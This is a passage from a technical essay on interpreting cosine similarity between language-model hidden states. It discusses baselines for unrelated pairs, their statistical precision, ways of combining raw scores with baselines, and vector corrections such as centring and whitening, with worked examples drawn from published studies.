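| The same prompt with only the tested element removed | That element contributes to the similarity |

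Two states can be much more similar just because they come from the same token. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, arbitrary tokens have an average cosine of 0.14, but Machina and Mercer found an average of 0.50 between occurrences of the same token. A cosine of 0.40 between two occurrences of "bank" would be far above the average for arbitrary tokens but below the average for occurrences of the same token, so it would not be evidence that the model gives "bank" the same meaning in both sentences.

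In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured how early in the network a text's state starts to resemble its final state, and tested several definitions of "unrelated" on the same data. For each of six models, they took 1,024 passages of 256 tokens and compared the last token's state at every layer with its own final state and with the final states of the other 1,023 passages. On average, the state was closer to its own final state from the first layer on. Leaving out passages from the same document hardly changed the cosine results. When they kept only passages that ended in the same token, the advantage shrank but persisted, so part of the early resemblance came from the last token itself rather than the text before it.

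Prompts of the same type also share a format, which can make their states more similar. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, argue that the middle layers work on the content of a question largely independently of its language. They measured the similarity between the last-token states of the same question in two languages. As a baseline, they used different questions from the same dataset in one language, and they averaged over 1,000 random draws. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the similarity between translations rose to a plateau in the middle layers and then fell, while the similarity between different questions fell and then rose. The different questions share a language and a type of task, so neither can explain the plateau. If the baseline had been random tokens from web text, the type of task alone could have explained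 a high similarity between translations.

Random draws can also produce related pairs. To avoid this, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* accepts only pairs of questions whose answers don't overlap. It also averages states over only the question's tokens, so that the template shared by all prompts cannot raise the baseline.

The strictest baseline removes only the relation being tested. For example, Patrawala and colleagues compare neighbouring layers at different tokens, which removes only the link to a shared token. For a model told to think of a word, the equivalent baseline uses the same instruction without that word.

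A baseline can also be too strict. If the claim is that a model represents capital cities similarly, pairs of other capitals are an unsuitable baseline because they share the property being tested. Subtracting their average cosine would remove the effect.

### How precise the estimate is

The standard deviation of the cosines measures how much unrelated pairs vary, while the standard error of their mean measures how far the estimated mean is likely to be from the true one. As the sample grows, the standard deviation settles at a fixed value and the standard error shrinks towards zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* shades a band of twice the standard error around the average cosine in one plot and twice the standard deviation in another. A reader who mistook the standard-error band for the normal range of unrelated pairs would judge almost every pair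 to be unusual.

The spread matters because a score can beat the average of unrelated pairs without beating most of them. Mudarisov and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which all states share one direction and the rest of each state is spread evenly over D other dimensions. Let a be the cosine between the remaining part of an intermediate state and that of its own final state. The fraction of unrelated final states that are closer is then about

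1 - Φ(a√D)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If D is 4,096 and a is 0.005, the state's own final state is closer than the average alternative, but about 37% of the alternatives, or 380 out of 1,023, are closer still. If a is 0.05, the expected number falls below one.

The standard error is easy to underestimate because pairs share states. Twenty sentences give 190 pairs but only 20 independent draws. A sentence whose state happens to lie close to the mean vector raises all 19 cosines in which it takes part. Suppose that single cosines have a standard deviation s, and that two cosines with one state in common have a correlation ρ. Among n states there are N = n(n - 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a state with 2(n - 2) others, so

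(standard error)² = s² × (1 + 2(n - 2)ρ) / N

If ρ were zero, all 190 pairs would count as independent. But ρ can be at most 0.5, because at least half of the variation comes from the state that the two pairs don't share. When ρ is 0.5, the bracket equals 19, and the 190 pairs count as only ten independent pairs, the same number we would get by splitting the 20 sentences into pairs with no sentence used twice.

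In *Lost in State Space*, the average cosine of 0.453 for Mamba's pooled outputs comes from ten sentences, or 45 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.328. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.05, but the true error could be as high as 0.15 because the pairs share sentences. The average for Mamba's final states, 0.9999, doesn't have this uncertainty because the cosines hardly vary among those ten sentences.

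The simplest remedy is to use each state only once. With 1,000 separate pairs and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.003, which is precise enough for most purposes. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* uses 1,000 random token pairs per layer.

If states are scarce, one can use all the pairs and estimate the error by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the average on many random resamples of the data. The resampling has to draw states, not pairs. *Finding Common Ground* (2026), a study of social-media users, has the same problem, because each user takes part in many pairs, and it resamples the users for this reason. For hidden states, one draws n states with replacement, computes the average cosine, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. A state drawn twice must not count as a pair with its own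 copy. If w_i is the number of times state i was drawn, the average without such pairs is

(‖Σ w_i û_i‖² - Σ w_i²) / (n² - Σ w_i²)

When several states come from one text, they are not independent either, and one should resample whole texts.

### When the first token swamps the average

A large sample doesn't help if one token dominates every vector in it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared pairs of related words in four models, averaging the token states of each input. In the left-to-right models, the cosine was at first close to 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones, because a single early token with huge values dominated the average. Leaving out the first position solved the problem.

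*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, the first token, whatever it is, acquires extreme values in the middle layers. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so attention transforms it in the same way in every prompt and pushes it towards the same direction. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), its values can become hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of other tokens.

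Suppose a text has ten tokens. The first has a state of length 100 along a direction that all texts share, and the other nine have states of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other. The average states of two such texts have a cosine of 10,000/(10,000 + 9), or 0.999, even if the other nine states in one text are at right angles to those in the other. Increasing the length to 100 tokens per text only lowers the cosine to 0.99.

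Excluding the first token is not always enough, because the states at full stops and line breaks can also have extreme values. Plotting the norm of each state against its position shows which tokens are affected. Any tokens excluded from the baseline must also be excluded from the states under study.

The exclusion doesn't bring the baseline down to zero either. In layer 8 of Phi-3-mini, Cárdenas Piepereit's baseline was still 0.805 after the exclusion, higher than the average of 0.689 for the 12 pairs of synonyms.

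### Two baselines for one Pythia model

Machina and Mercer found an average cosine of 0.14 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which would make it unusually isotropic. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* sampled different states from the same model and found an average of about 0.8. That would make it far less isotropic than the Llama and Mistral models, which average about 0.2.

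| | Machina and Mercer | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Four parts of the Pile, Pythia's training data | 10,000 prompts from WikiText |
| Tokens | All tokens | The last token of each prompt |
| Layers | After the final normalisation | All layers except the last |
| Average cosine | 0.14 | About 0.8 |

The choice of layer probably explains most of the gap, since Machina and Mercer's averages for this model are high until the last layer. When *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* includes the last layer, its average also drops at that layer, most clearly in Pythia, and the paper attributes the drop to the normalisation. The choice of texts and tokens may also contribute, but neither study varied them separately.

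Older measurements fit this explanation. Pythia uses the architecture of GPT-NeoX, and *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* found substantial average cosines inside GPT-NeoX-20B but much lower ones in two Llama-2 models. Someone who relied on the figure of 0.14 when studying Pythia's middle layers would mistake a cosine of 0.6 for strong similarity, although the last-token states of two unrelated prompts have a cosine well above 0.6 there.

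The choice of tokens can matter just as much within a single layer. The roughly constant average cosine of 0.2 for Llama applies to the last tokens of different prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) compared tokens within the same prompt and found that their cosines rise over Llama's layers. These tokens share preceding text, so a study that compares words within one sentence needs a baseline computed from pairs of words within sentences.

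## Combining a raw score with its baseline

Researchers combine a raw score s with its baseline b in at least five ways. Each measures something different, and they can give different results for which of two pairs is more similar. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the scores of unrelated pairs, and c_i is the score of a matched control for item i. The control keeps everything about the pair except the relation being tested.

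| Reading | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | s - b | How far is the score above that of a typical unrelated pair? |
| Share of headroom | (s - b) / (1 - b) | How much of the way from a typical unrelated pair to an identical pair does the score go? |
| z-score | (s - b) / σ | How large is the excess compared with the usual scatter of unrelated pairs? |
| Percentile | Fraction of unrelated pairs that score below s | How rarely does an unrelated pair score this high? |
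| Paired difference | Average of s_i - c_i | How much does the tested relation add to the score of the same item? |

### The five readings in use

Ethayarajh corrects a raw score by subtracting the baseline from it. *Lost in Context?* (2022) does the same, subtracting the average similarity among 10,000 random words from the similarity between words used in the same sense.

The share of headroom comes from work on machine translation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) grades a generated sentence by matching each of its tokens to the most similar token in a reference sentence, doing the same for each reference token, and averaging the cosines. The raw scores fall in a narrow range. To make them more readable, Zhang and colleagues computed the average score b of a million random sentence pairs for each language and model, then rescaled every score s to (s - b)/(1 - b). An unrelated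 pair then scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1.

A z-score is useful for comparing measures that are on different scales. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) reconstructs text from brain activity and grades it with several measures, including word overlap and the cosine between sentence vectors. For each test text, the study generates 200 sequences by running the same search procedure with random choices. It then reports each real score as the number of standard deviations above the mean score of the random sequences.

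Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo (2023), in *Taken by Surprise*, use the percentile and give each word its own baseline. Their surprise score is the probability that a randomly chosen word is less similar to a given word than the word under test is. In the model they used as an example, "dog" has a cosine of 0.850 with "potato" and 0.849 with "Alsatian", a breed of dog. But "potato" has a higher average cosine with the words of an English dictionary:

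| Word | Cosine with "dog" | Average cosine with all words | Standard deviation | z-score | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsatian | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.022 | 3.6 | 100.0% |
| potato | 0.850 | 0.805 | 0.020 | 2.3 | 98.7% |
| the | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.020 | 2.1 | 98.0% |

In a test on five sets of texts, choosing the label with the highest surprise score instead of the highest cosine raised the same model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 64.1%. Most of that gain came from film reviews, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 83.9%.

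Percentiles stop being informative at the top. "Alsatian" and "dog" both have a surprise score of 100.0% when compared with "dog", although their cosines are 0.849 and 1. If percentiles are computed by counting pairs instead of assuming a normal distribution, a sample of 1,000 unrelated pairs can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand score from a one-in-a-million score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a percentile is evidence that a similarity exceeds chance, while an effect size measures by how much.

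In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) use a simple control for the paired difference. They compared answers from five language models with human replies to 11,528 questions on Reddit. For the control, they scored each question's replies against the answer that the same model had given to a different question. The control answers are the real answers in a different order, so the two sets have exactly the same lengths and style. Because every question has its own difference, they could also check whether longer answers had larger differences. Length typically explained only about 3% of the variation.

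In their data, the cosine between sentence vectors was about 24 percentage points higher for real answers than for the controls. BERTScore's precision, which measures how well the reply covers the answer's tokens, was only 1 to 3 points higher. In standard deviations, however, the gaps were about 2 and 0.8, so they are much closer in size than the raw differences suggest.

The share of headroom a score covers depends on the baseline used. BERTScore's combined score, F1, was between 85.3% and 86.6% for the five models, and the standard rescaling turned this into 19.8% to 26.6%. But the control answers still scored 13.8% after rescaling, rather than zero, probably partly because Krishnappa and colleagues kept each answer's best score over all the replies to a question. The best of many unrelated scores is higher than their average. If b is instead the controls' raw average of 84.2%, the real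 answers cover only 7% to 15% of the headroom.

### When the choice matters

When b and σ are fixed, the difference, the share of headroom and the z-score all increase with s, so they rank pairs in the same order as the raw cosine. The percentile does too, apart from ties. The raw cosine is therefore enough for ranking pairs within one layer.

The choice matters when the baseline differs between items, as with "potato" and "Alsatian", or between layers or models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models that turn sentences into vectors. The models ranked sentence pairs almost equally well, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.76 out of 1 for one model and 0.19 for another.

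The next table compares a pair of states in layer A with a pair in layer B. The numbers are invented.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score s | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Baseline b | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Share of headroom | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| z-score | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The difference between the raw score and its baseline is four times as large for the pair in layer B as for the pair in layer A, but the share of headroom is almost twice as large for the pair in layer A. The two pairs have the same z-score, so they are equally unusual by that measure.

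The percentile depends on the shape of the distribution. If the scores of unrelated pairs are normally distributed, 99.4% of them fall below a z-score of 2.5, and the two layers again have the same percentile. For other distributions, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that at least 1 - 1/(1 + 2.5²), or 86%, fall below 2.5.

The paired difference depends on the controls. Suppose both pairs come from prompts with the same template, and control pairs with that template but different content score 0.89 in layer A and 0.28 in layer B. The paired differences, in plain cosine units, are then 0.04 in layer A and 0.02 in layer B, so the difference is larger in layer A. Most of the layer B pair's excess over the baseline came from the template.

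### What the readings measure in the mean-plus-noise model

The model from earlier, in which each state is the mean vector μ plus a deviation e, shows how the readings are related. Suppose that every deviation has the same squared length v and is at right angles to μ. Every state then has the squared length ‖μ‖² + v, and two states have the cosine

s = (‖μ‖² + e_1 · e_2) / (‖μ‖² + v)

Let r be the cosine between the two deviations, which is the cosine of the states after centring, that is, after subtracting the mean vector from each. Then e_1 · e_2 = rv. Since b = ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + v), the headroom 1 - b is v/(‖μ‖² + v), and

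s = b + r(1 - b)

For example, if b is 0.90 and r is 0.5, then s is 0.95, as in the earlier case with one coordinate fixed at 30.

Solving for r gives (s - b)/(1 - b), the share of headroom. Under these assumptions, the share of headroom is therefore the cosine the states would have without the component common to all states. The difference s - b equals r(1 - b), so subtracting the baseline multiplies r by the headroom. In the two-layer example, r is 0.42 in layer A and 0.22 in layer B. Subtraction multiplies the first by 0.12 and the second by 0.90, which reverses their order.

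The paired difference between a raw score s and its matched control c also shrinks as the baseline b rises. If their deviations have cosines r and r_c, then s - c = (r - r_c)(1 - b). Matched controls remove the effect of a shared template, but they don't make layers with different baselines comparable.

The z-score doesn't depend on the headroom. For unrelated pairs, r has a standard deviation of 1/√k, where k is the effective number of directions in which the states vary. Their cosines therefore have a standard deviation of (1 - b)/√k, and dividing r(1 - b) by this gives

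z = r√k

The two pairs tie because the layers differ in k, the number of effective directions. The standard deviations in the example imply that k is (0.12/0.02)², or 36, in layer A and (0.90/0.08)², or about 127, in layer B. The pair in layer A has the higher r, but unrelated pairs also reach high values of r more often in that layer because it has fewer effective directions.

The share of headroom is thus better for comparing how similar states are across layers, while the z-score or percentile is better for judging whether the similarity could be due to chance. The raw score minus the baseline is safe to compare only between layers or models with about the same baseline.

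### GPT-2's last layer

Adjusted self-similarity is a word's raw self-similarity minus the baseline b, the average cosine between random words, so it can't exceed 1 - b. Ethayarajh interprets it on a scale from 0, where a word's states depend on context as much as possible, to 1, where they don't depend on it at all. If b is 0.99, a word with exactly the same vector in every sentence would score 0.01 and look almost entirely context-specific.

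Ethayarajh described the states in GPT-2's last layer as "almost maximally context-specific". Because the baseline b is close to 1 there, the adjusted score had to be close to 0 whatever the states encode. The downward trend over the upper layers is unreliable evidence for the same reason. If the centred states of a word had a cosine of 0.5 in every layer, the adjusted self-similarity would be 0.20 in a middle layer with a baseline of 0.6 and 0.005 in a last layer with a baseline of 0.99, even though context would matter equally in both.

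An adjusted score can't show whether GPT-2's last layer keeps a word's states alike, because the layer's baseline is so close to the maximum cosine of 1.

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) shows the opposite effect. It removed outlier dimensions from BERT and RoBERTa, which brought the average cosine of random words close to zero, and found that the adjusted self-similarity rose. The paper interprets this rise as a word's vectors moving closer together. But RoBERTa's baseline had been above 0.5 in every layer after the first, so the headroom at least doubled, and the adjusted score would have at least doubled even if r had stayed the same.

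### When the share of headroom misleads

The formula s = b + r(1 - b) assumes that the deviations have equal lengths. If ‖μ‖² is 9 and v is 1 for a typical state, b is 0.90. Two states unusually close to the mean vector, whose deviations have a squared length of 0.25 and are at right angles to each other, have a cosine of 9/9.25, or 0.973. Their share of headroom is 0.73, although r is zero. If their deviations had a squared length of 4 instead, the cosine would be 9/13, or 0.69, and the share would be -2.1.

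A share below -1 is a sign that the assumptions have failed, because r is a cosine and can't be below -1. Ethayarajh's hypothetical example, in which a word has a self-similarity of 0.95 and random words have an average cosine of 0.99, gives a share of -4. These two values could occur together only if the word's states lay unusually far from the mean vector or varied along it.

The formula also assumes that all states share one mean vector. If English and Finnish texts have different means, two unrelated English texts will be more alike than the average pair from a mixed sample, and the share of headroom will include similarity due to their shared language. The earlier example with a coordinate of either 30 or -30 is an extreme case, in which b is zero and so the share of headroom equals the raw cosine.

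Even when the assumptions hold, a small headroom magnifies errors. If g is the share of headroom, a small error δ in the raw score changes it by

δ / (1 - b)

and the same error in the baseline changes it by

-δ(1 - g) / (1 - b)

An error of 0.002 in s changes g by about 0.002 when b = 0.10, but by 0.2 when b = 0.99. In the second case, if the true score is 0.995, g could come out anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The headroom can be about this small in practice; it is 0.012 in a Gemma 3 model discussed below. Subtracting the baseline makes the problem harder to see because the result and its error are both small, but the result is no more informative. Researchers should therefore report s, b and σ alongside any combined score, with enough decimal places to recompute it.

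### Anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity

In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) used a later version of Ethayarajh's correction to measure how strongly a language model's states depend on text thousands of tokens back. They split each text into a long prefix and a short suffix, and ran the model once on the original text and once with all or part of the prefix shuffled. They computed the cosine between the two states of each suffix token and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens. An average close to 1 means that shuffling the prefix hardly affected the states.

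The baseline is the average cosine over 500 million pairs of states, drawn from the pooled suffix states of the original and shuffled texts. The *anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity*, or ACCS, is the self-similarity s minus this baseline b, so its maximum is the headroom, 1 - b.

The table shows the effect of shuffling the first half of the prefix in public-domain books. The researchers trained all six models themselves, each with about half a billion parameters. RoPE and ALiBi are two ways of encoding token positions in a transformer, mLSTM and Mamba-2 are recurrent models, and Griffin and HybridMamba combine recurrent layers with attention. The last column divides ACCS by the headroom.

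| Model | Baseline | Self-similarity | ACCS | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with RoPE | 0.933 | 0.969 | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| Griffin | 0.709 | 0.875 | 0.167 | 0.57 |
| HybridMamba | 0.636 | 0.891 | 0.255 | 0.70 |
| Transformer with ALiBi | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 1.00 |
| mLSTM | 0.268 | 0.996 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.202 | 0.999 | 0.798 | 1.00 |

Shuffling had almost no effect on the last three models, but their ACCS ranges from 0.36 to 0.80 because their baselines differ. The transformer with RoPE has less than a quarter of Griffin's ACCS but almost the same share of headroom. Sun and Hsieh note that the transformer's low ACCS comes mainly from its high baseline.

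Several of their conclusions still hold when similarity is measured by the share of headroom. They group the ALiBi transformer with the recurrent models as depending mostly on nearby text, and the shares support this better than ACCS does. They also find that the RoPE transformer is unusually sensitive to distant text on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Shuffling only the first tenth of the prefix lowered the RoPE transformer's share to about 0.58, compared with 0.85 for Griffin and 0.94 for HybridMamba.

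Other conclusions are not supported when ACCS is expressed as a share of headroom. In a second experiment, Sun and Hsieh built sequences of random tokens with a periodically repeated string and shuffled the whole prefix. At 8,192 tokens, ACCS was 0.20 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.16 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter base model. They inferred that the tuned model encodes more of the prefix than the others, and that the largest model encodes less at short lengths but catches up as the sequences grow. The shares of headroom, however, are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.37, and the three models are within 0.03 of each other at each of the five lengths tested. The differences in ACCS come almost entirely from the baselines, which were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.39 at 8,192 tokens.

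The baseline can also produce a trend within one model. RoPE has a setting, its base, that controls how quickly the influence of distant tokens fades. Sun and Hsieh varied it in their RoPE transformer without retraining, using texts of about 4,000 tokens with the first half of the prefix shuffled:

| RoPE base | Baseline | Self-similarity | ACCS | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.696 | 0.821 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
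| 160,000 | 0.502 | 0.968 | 0.466 | 0.94 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 | 0.959 | 0.348 | 0.89 |

They interpret the rise in ACCS as a sign that distant text has less influence, and the later fall as a sign that its influence grows again. The rise is large whether measured by ACCS or by the share of headroom. But the fall is mostly due to the higher baseline, since ACCS drops by a quarter and the share of headroom by only about 5%.

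ACCS was negative in a few cases. With synthetic sequences of 2,048 tokens, the RoPE transformer had a self-similarity of 0.666 and a baseline of 0.707, so a token's two states were less alike than an average pair in the pool. Shuffling may move all the states in a common direction, giving the original and shuffled texts different mean vectors. Self-similarity compares a state from an original text with one from a shuffled text, but about half of the baseline pairs come from the same condition and share a mean. A baseline that pairs different tokens, one from an original text and one from a shuffled text, would avoid this mismatch.

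## Changing the vectors instead of the score

Subtracting a baseline from every score in a layer doesn't affect the ranking of the pairs, but changing the vectors before computing the cosines can reverse it.

Suppose a layer has the mean vector (5, 0), and three of its states are p = (5, 1), q = (5, -1) and r = (5, 4). Subtracting the mean turns them into (0, 1), (0, -1) and (0, 4).

| Pair | Raw cosine | Raw cosine minus a baseline of 0.85 | Cosine after centring |
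|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.92 | 0.07 | -1 |
| p and r | 0.89 | 0.04 | 1 |

The states p and r differ from the average state in the same direction, while p and q differ from it in opposite directions. The raw cosine is nevertheless higher for p and q than for p and r, because q lies close to the mean vector and so is fairly similar to everything in the layer. Subtracting a baseline from both cosines doesn't change their order.

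The formula s = b + r(1 - b) does not show this effect because it is based on the assumption that all deviations from the mean have the same length. Under that assumption, centring would stretch the scale of the similarity scores without changing their order.

### Four corrections

In the table, μ is the mean vector, σ_j is the standard deviation of coordinate j, u_i is the i-th principal axis of the states, and λ_i is the variance along it.

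| Correction | Formula | What it removes | What one has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | h - μ | The shared offset | d means |
| Standardising | (h_j - μ_j) / σ_j for each coordinate j | The offset and differences in scale between coordinates | d means and d standard deviations |
| Component removal | (h - μ) - Σ (u_i · (h - μ)) u_i, for i = 1 to D | The offset and the D directions with the most variance | The mean vector and D directions |
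| Whitening | u_i · (h - μ) / √λ_i for each axis i | The offset, all differences in variance and all correlations | The mean vector and all variances and correlations |

**Centring** needs little data. Subtracting a mean vector estimated from n separate states leaves unrelated states with a baseline cosine of about 1/(n + 1), or 0.01 for 100 states. Centring a small group on its own mean is riskier because the deviations then add up to zero. If the deviations in a group of n states have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly -1/(n - 1). This average is -0.11 for ten such states, and two states always score -1, whatever they encode.

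The mean also has to come from the right population. Subtracting a mean computed from English encyclopedia articles leaves an offset in states from Finnish text or program code. A mean computed from the texts under study removes whatever those texts have in common, which may be the property of interest. Mu and Viswanath (2017) make this point in *All-but-the-Top* about an earlier method that removed the top direction of each dataset separately. In a set of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles share.

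The weighting within one population also matters. The usual mean of a set of word vectors counts every vocabulary entry once, so rare words dominate it. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency in text. In one comparison on sentence-level tasks, this weighting raised the score from 45.2 to 52.3 with centring and from 52.2 to 66.9 with whitening. Hidden states sampled from running text are already weighted this way, unlike a set with one average state per word.

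Centring can't help with a large coordinate that varies. In the earlier example with a coordinate of either 30 or -30, the mean is zero, so centring changes nothing and the sign still determines which pairs look alike.

**Standardising** deals with that case by giving every coordinate the same variance. It can also amplify noise, because a coordinate that hardly varies gets as much weight as one that varies a lot. In the early layer of Gemma-2 mentioned above, for example, word identity accounts for less of the variance after standardising. The method also rescales each coordinate separately, so a dominant direction that combines many coordinates of ordinary size stays dominant.

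**Component removal** finds such directions wherever they point. Mu and Viswanath developed it for older systems such as word2vec and GloVe. In the five sets of English vectors they describe, the mean vector is between 25% and 54% as long as the average word vector, which implies baseline cosines of roughly 0.06 to 0.29. After centring, a few directions still accounted for much of the variance. The top two encoded word frequency to a significant degree, so the uncorrected cosine partly measured whether two words were equally common.

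Removing two directions from GloVe raised its agreement with human similarity ratings by an average of 2.4 points out of 100 over seven datasets, although agreement fell by 2.6 points on one of them. Removing three directions from word2vec raised its agreement by about one point.

Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about d/100 directions, or 7 for GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 41 for a model with 4,096. The number is a judgement call, and a direction with high variance may carry the content one wants to compare. Their printed algorithm computes the part to remove from the original vector instead of the centred one, which leaves a constant offset of -(u_i · μ) along each removed direction. Because hidden states have long mean vectors, this offset can make the baseline cosine high again. The formula in the table avoids this problem.

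**Whitening** changes the vectors the most and is the easiest method to get wrong. Suppose states have 10 content directions, each with variance 1, and 90 noise directions, each with variance 0.01. If the content parts of two states have a cosine of 0.9 and their noise is unrelated, their overall cosine is about 9/10.9, or 0.83. After whitening, each noise direction counts as much as each content direction, and the cosine drops to 9/100, or 0.09.

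Whitening also needs far more data. For d = 4,096, it requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and correlations. A sample with fewer states than dimensions has no variance in some directions, so the formula divides by zero. If only the directions that do vary are used, whitening n states in n - 1 directions places them all at the same distance from one another. Every pair then gets a cosine of -1/(n - 1), barring duplicates and similar coincidences. With 1,000 states, translations and unrelated texts both get -0.001. Estimating the whitening from a much larger separate sample avoids this, as does keeping only the directions with the most variance.

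Another approach is to replace each value in a vector with its rank among that vector's values, then correlate the ranks. This needs no sample of other states, and a huge coordinate counts only as the highest or lowest rank. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures and concluded that the degree of anisotropy determines whether cosine or a rank-based measure works better.

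### Agreement with human judgements

These corrections reorder pairs, so judging whether the new order is better requires an outside standard. Timkey and van Schijndel used human ratings of how similar two words are. They took 4,577 word pairs from four datasets and represented each word by the average of its states in 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For every layer of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet, they measured how well the ranking of pairs by cosine matched the ranking by human rating.

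With the original states, similarity scores from the last layers matched human judgments poorly. Earlier researchers had seen the same decline and concluded that the last layers lose general information about words as they specialise in the model's training task. Standardising improved the match in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. The late layers then matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers, or better. The late layers had contained the information about word meaning, but the cosine had mostly reflected a few outlier dimensions.

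The other corrections were less reliable:

- Centring alone helped substantially in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary a great deal.
- Removing the top seven components generally worked, but agreement stayed poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In RoBERTa, removing only one component gave better results. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of components helped significantly.
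- Ranks improved agreement in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising or component removal.

This is good evidence for standardising in these four models, because the correction did not use the human ratings. It is weaker evidence for other uses. Averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the effect of context, so the test provides little evidence about comparing two single states. The models' vectors also have only 768 coordinates, and in a newer model the differences in scale that standardising removes may carry useful information.

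Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses after deleting the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine. As described earlier, GPT-2's last layer then no longer looked almost entirely context-specific. Ethayarajh had also found that the similarity between words in the same sentence followed a different pattern in each model. Without the five coordinates, this similarity rose steadily with depth in much the same way across the models.

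Ethayarajh had already subtracted a baseline for every layer, but this was not enough. The differences between models came largely from coordinates specific to each model and layer.

### Centring a model's output vectors

The output vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, also share a component. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that the output vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector. This implies that the baseline cosine between pairs of output vectors is at least 0.518², or 0.27. After centring, the average cosine with the original mean vector was -0.005.

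Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the tokens most closely associated with each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in a layer's attention step. They projected every token's output vector onto the directions that a head reads from or writes to, and ranked the tokens by the length of the projection. Tokens with long output vectors tended to rank highest. Many of these are very rare, including "glitch tokens", which have barely been trained. Scaling all the output vectors to length 1 solved this problem but caused another.

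In GPT-2, part of each token's score is the same for every prompt. This part is the dot product of the token's output vector with the constants that the final normalisation step adds, and it reflects how probable the token is in general. When Yamagiwa and colleagues scaled the output vectors to length 1 without centring them, these dot products lost nearly all their correlation with their original values. The correlation stayed strong when they centred the vectors first.

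This happens because the mean vector points partly away from those constants, so it adds the same negative amount to every token's dot product. Dividing by the vector's length turns this amount into a penalty that is largest for short vectors, which tend to belong to common tokens. Cosine also divides by length, so it has the same problem with uncentred vectors.

Centring the output vectors does not change the predicted probabilities, because subtracting the same vector from all of them changes every token's score by the same amount. Centring hidden states does not generally preserve the probabilities.

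### The shared part can carry information

Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that the average cosine of a group of texts is related to how well the model predicts them. Their measure, dispersion, is the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs, which equals the headroom. They measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

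Researchers drew 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens, sorted them by perplexity and divided them into groups of, for example, 100 segments. Groups with lower perplexity had more dispersed final-layer states, so texts that the model predicts well have states that are less similar to each other. The relation held for Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models. In Llama 3.2 1B, it was absent in the early layers and became stronger with depth.

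Training appears to spread out a model's states even for closely related texts. Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 passages, where all the passages in a group lead up to the same ten words. As Llama 3.2 1B trained, its states for these passages moved apart both within and between groups.

Researchers tested whether dispersion also improves prediction by training GPT-2 with an extra term that rewards dispersion. After 1,000 steps, perplexity on encyclopedia text was 108.2 with the term and 111.3 without it at one learning rate, and 82.0 and 83.0 at another. The gains were larger when they mixed encyclopedia text with program code and pushed the vectors for the two kinds of text apart. For example, perplexity on the encyclopedia text fell from 171.7 to 158.8. These training runs were very short and the models were poor, so the results are only modest evidence that dispersion causes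 better prediction. The evidence that the two are correlated is much stronger.

Centring can therefore discard real information about groups, but not about which pairs within a group are alike. Centring each group on its own mean brings every group's average cosine close to zero and removes the relation with perplexity. Subtracting a single mean vector from all the groups may preserve some of the difference between them. It is safest to record the baseline and the length of the mean vector before subtracting anything.

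If hard-to-predict texts have more similar final states, the final states of a set of odd or garbled prompts may have high cosines just because the model predicts those prompts badly. The unrelated texts in the baseline should therefore be about as predictable as the texts under study.

### Identical predictions, different cosines

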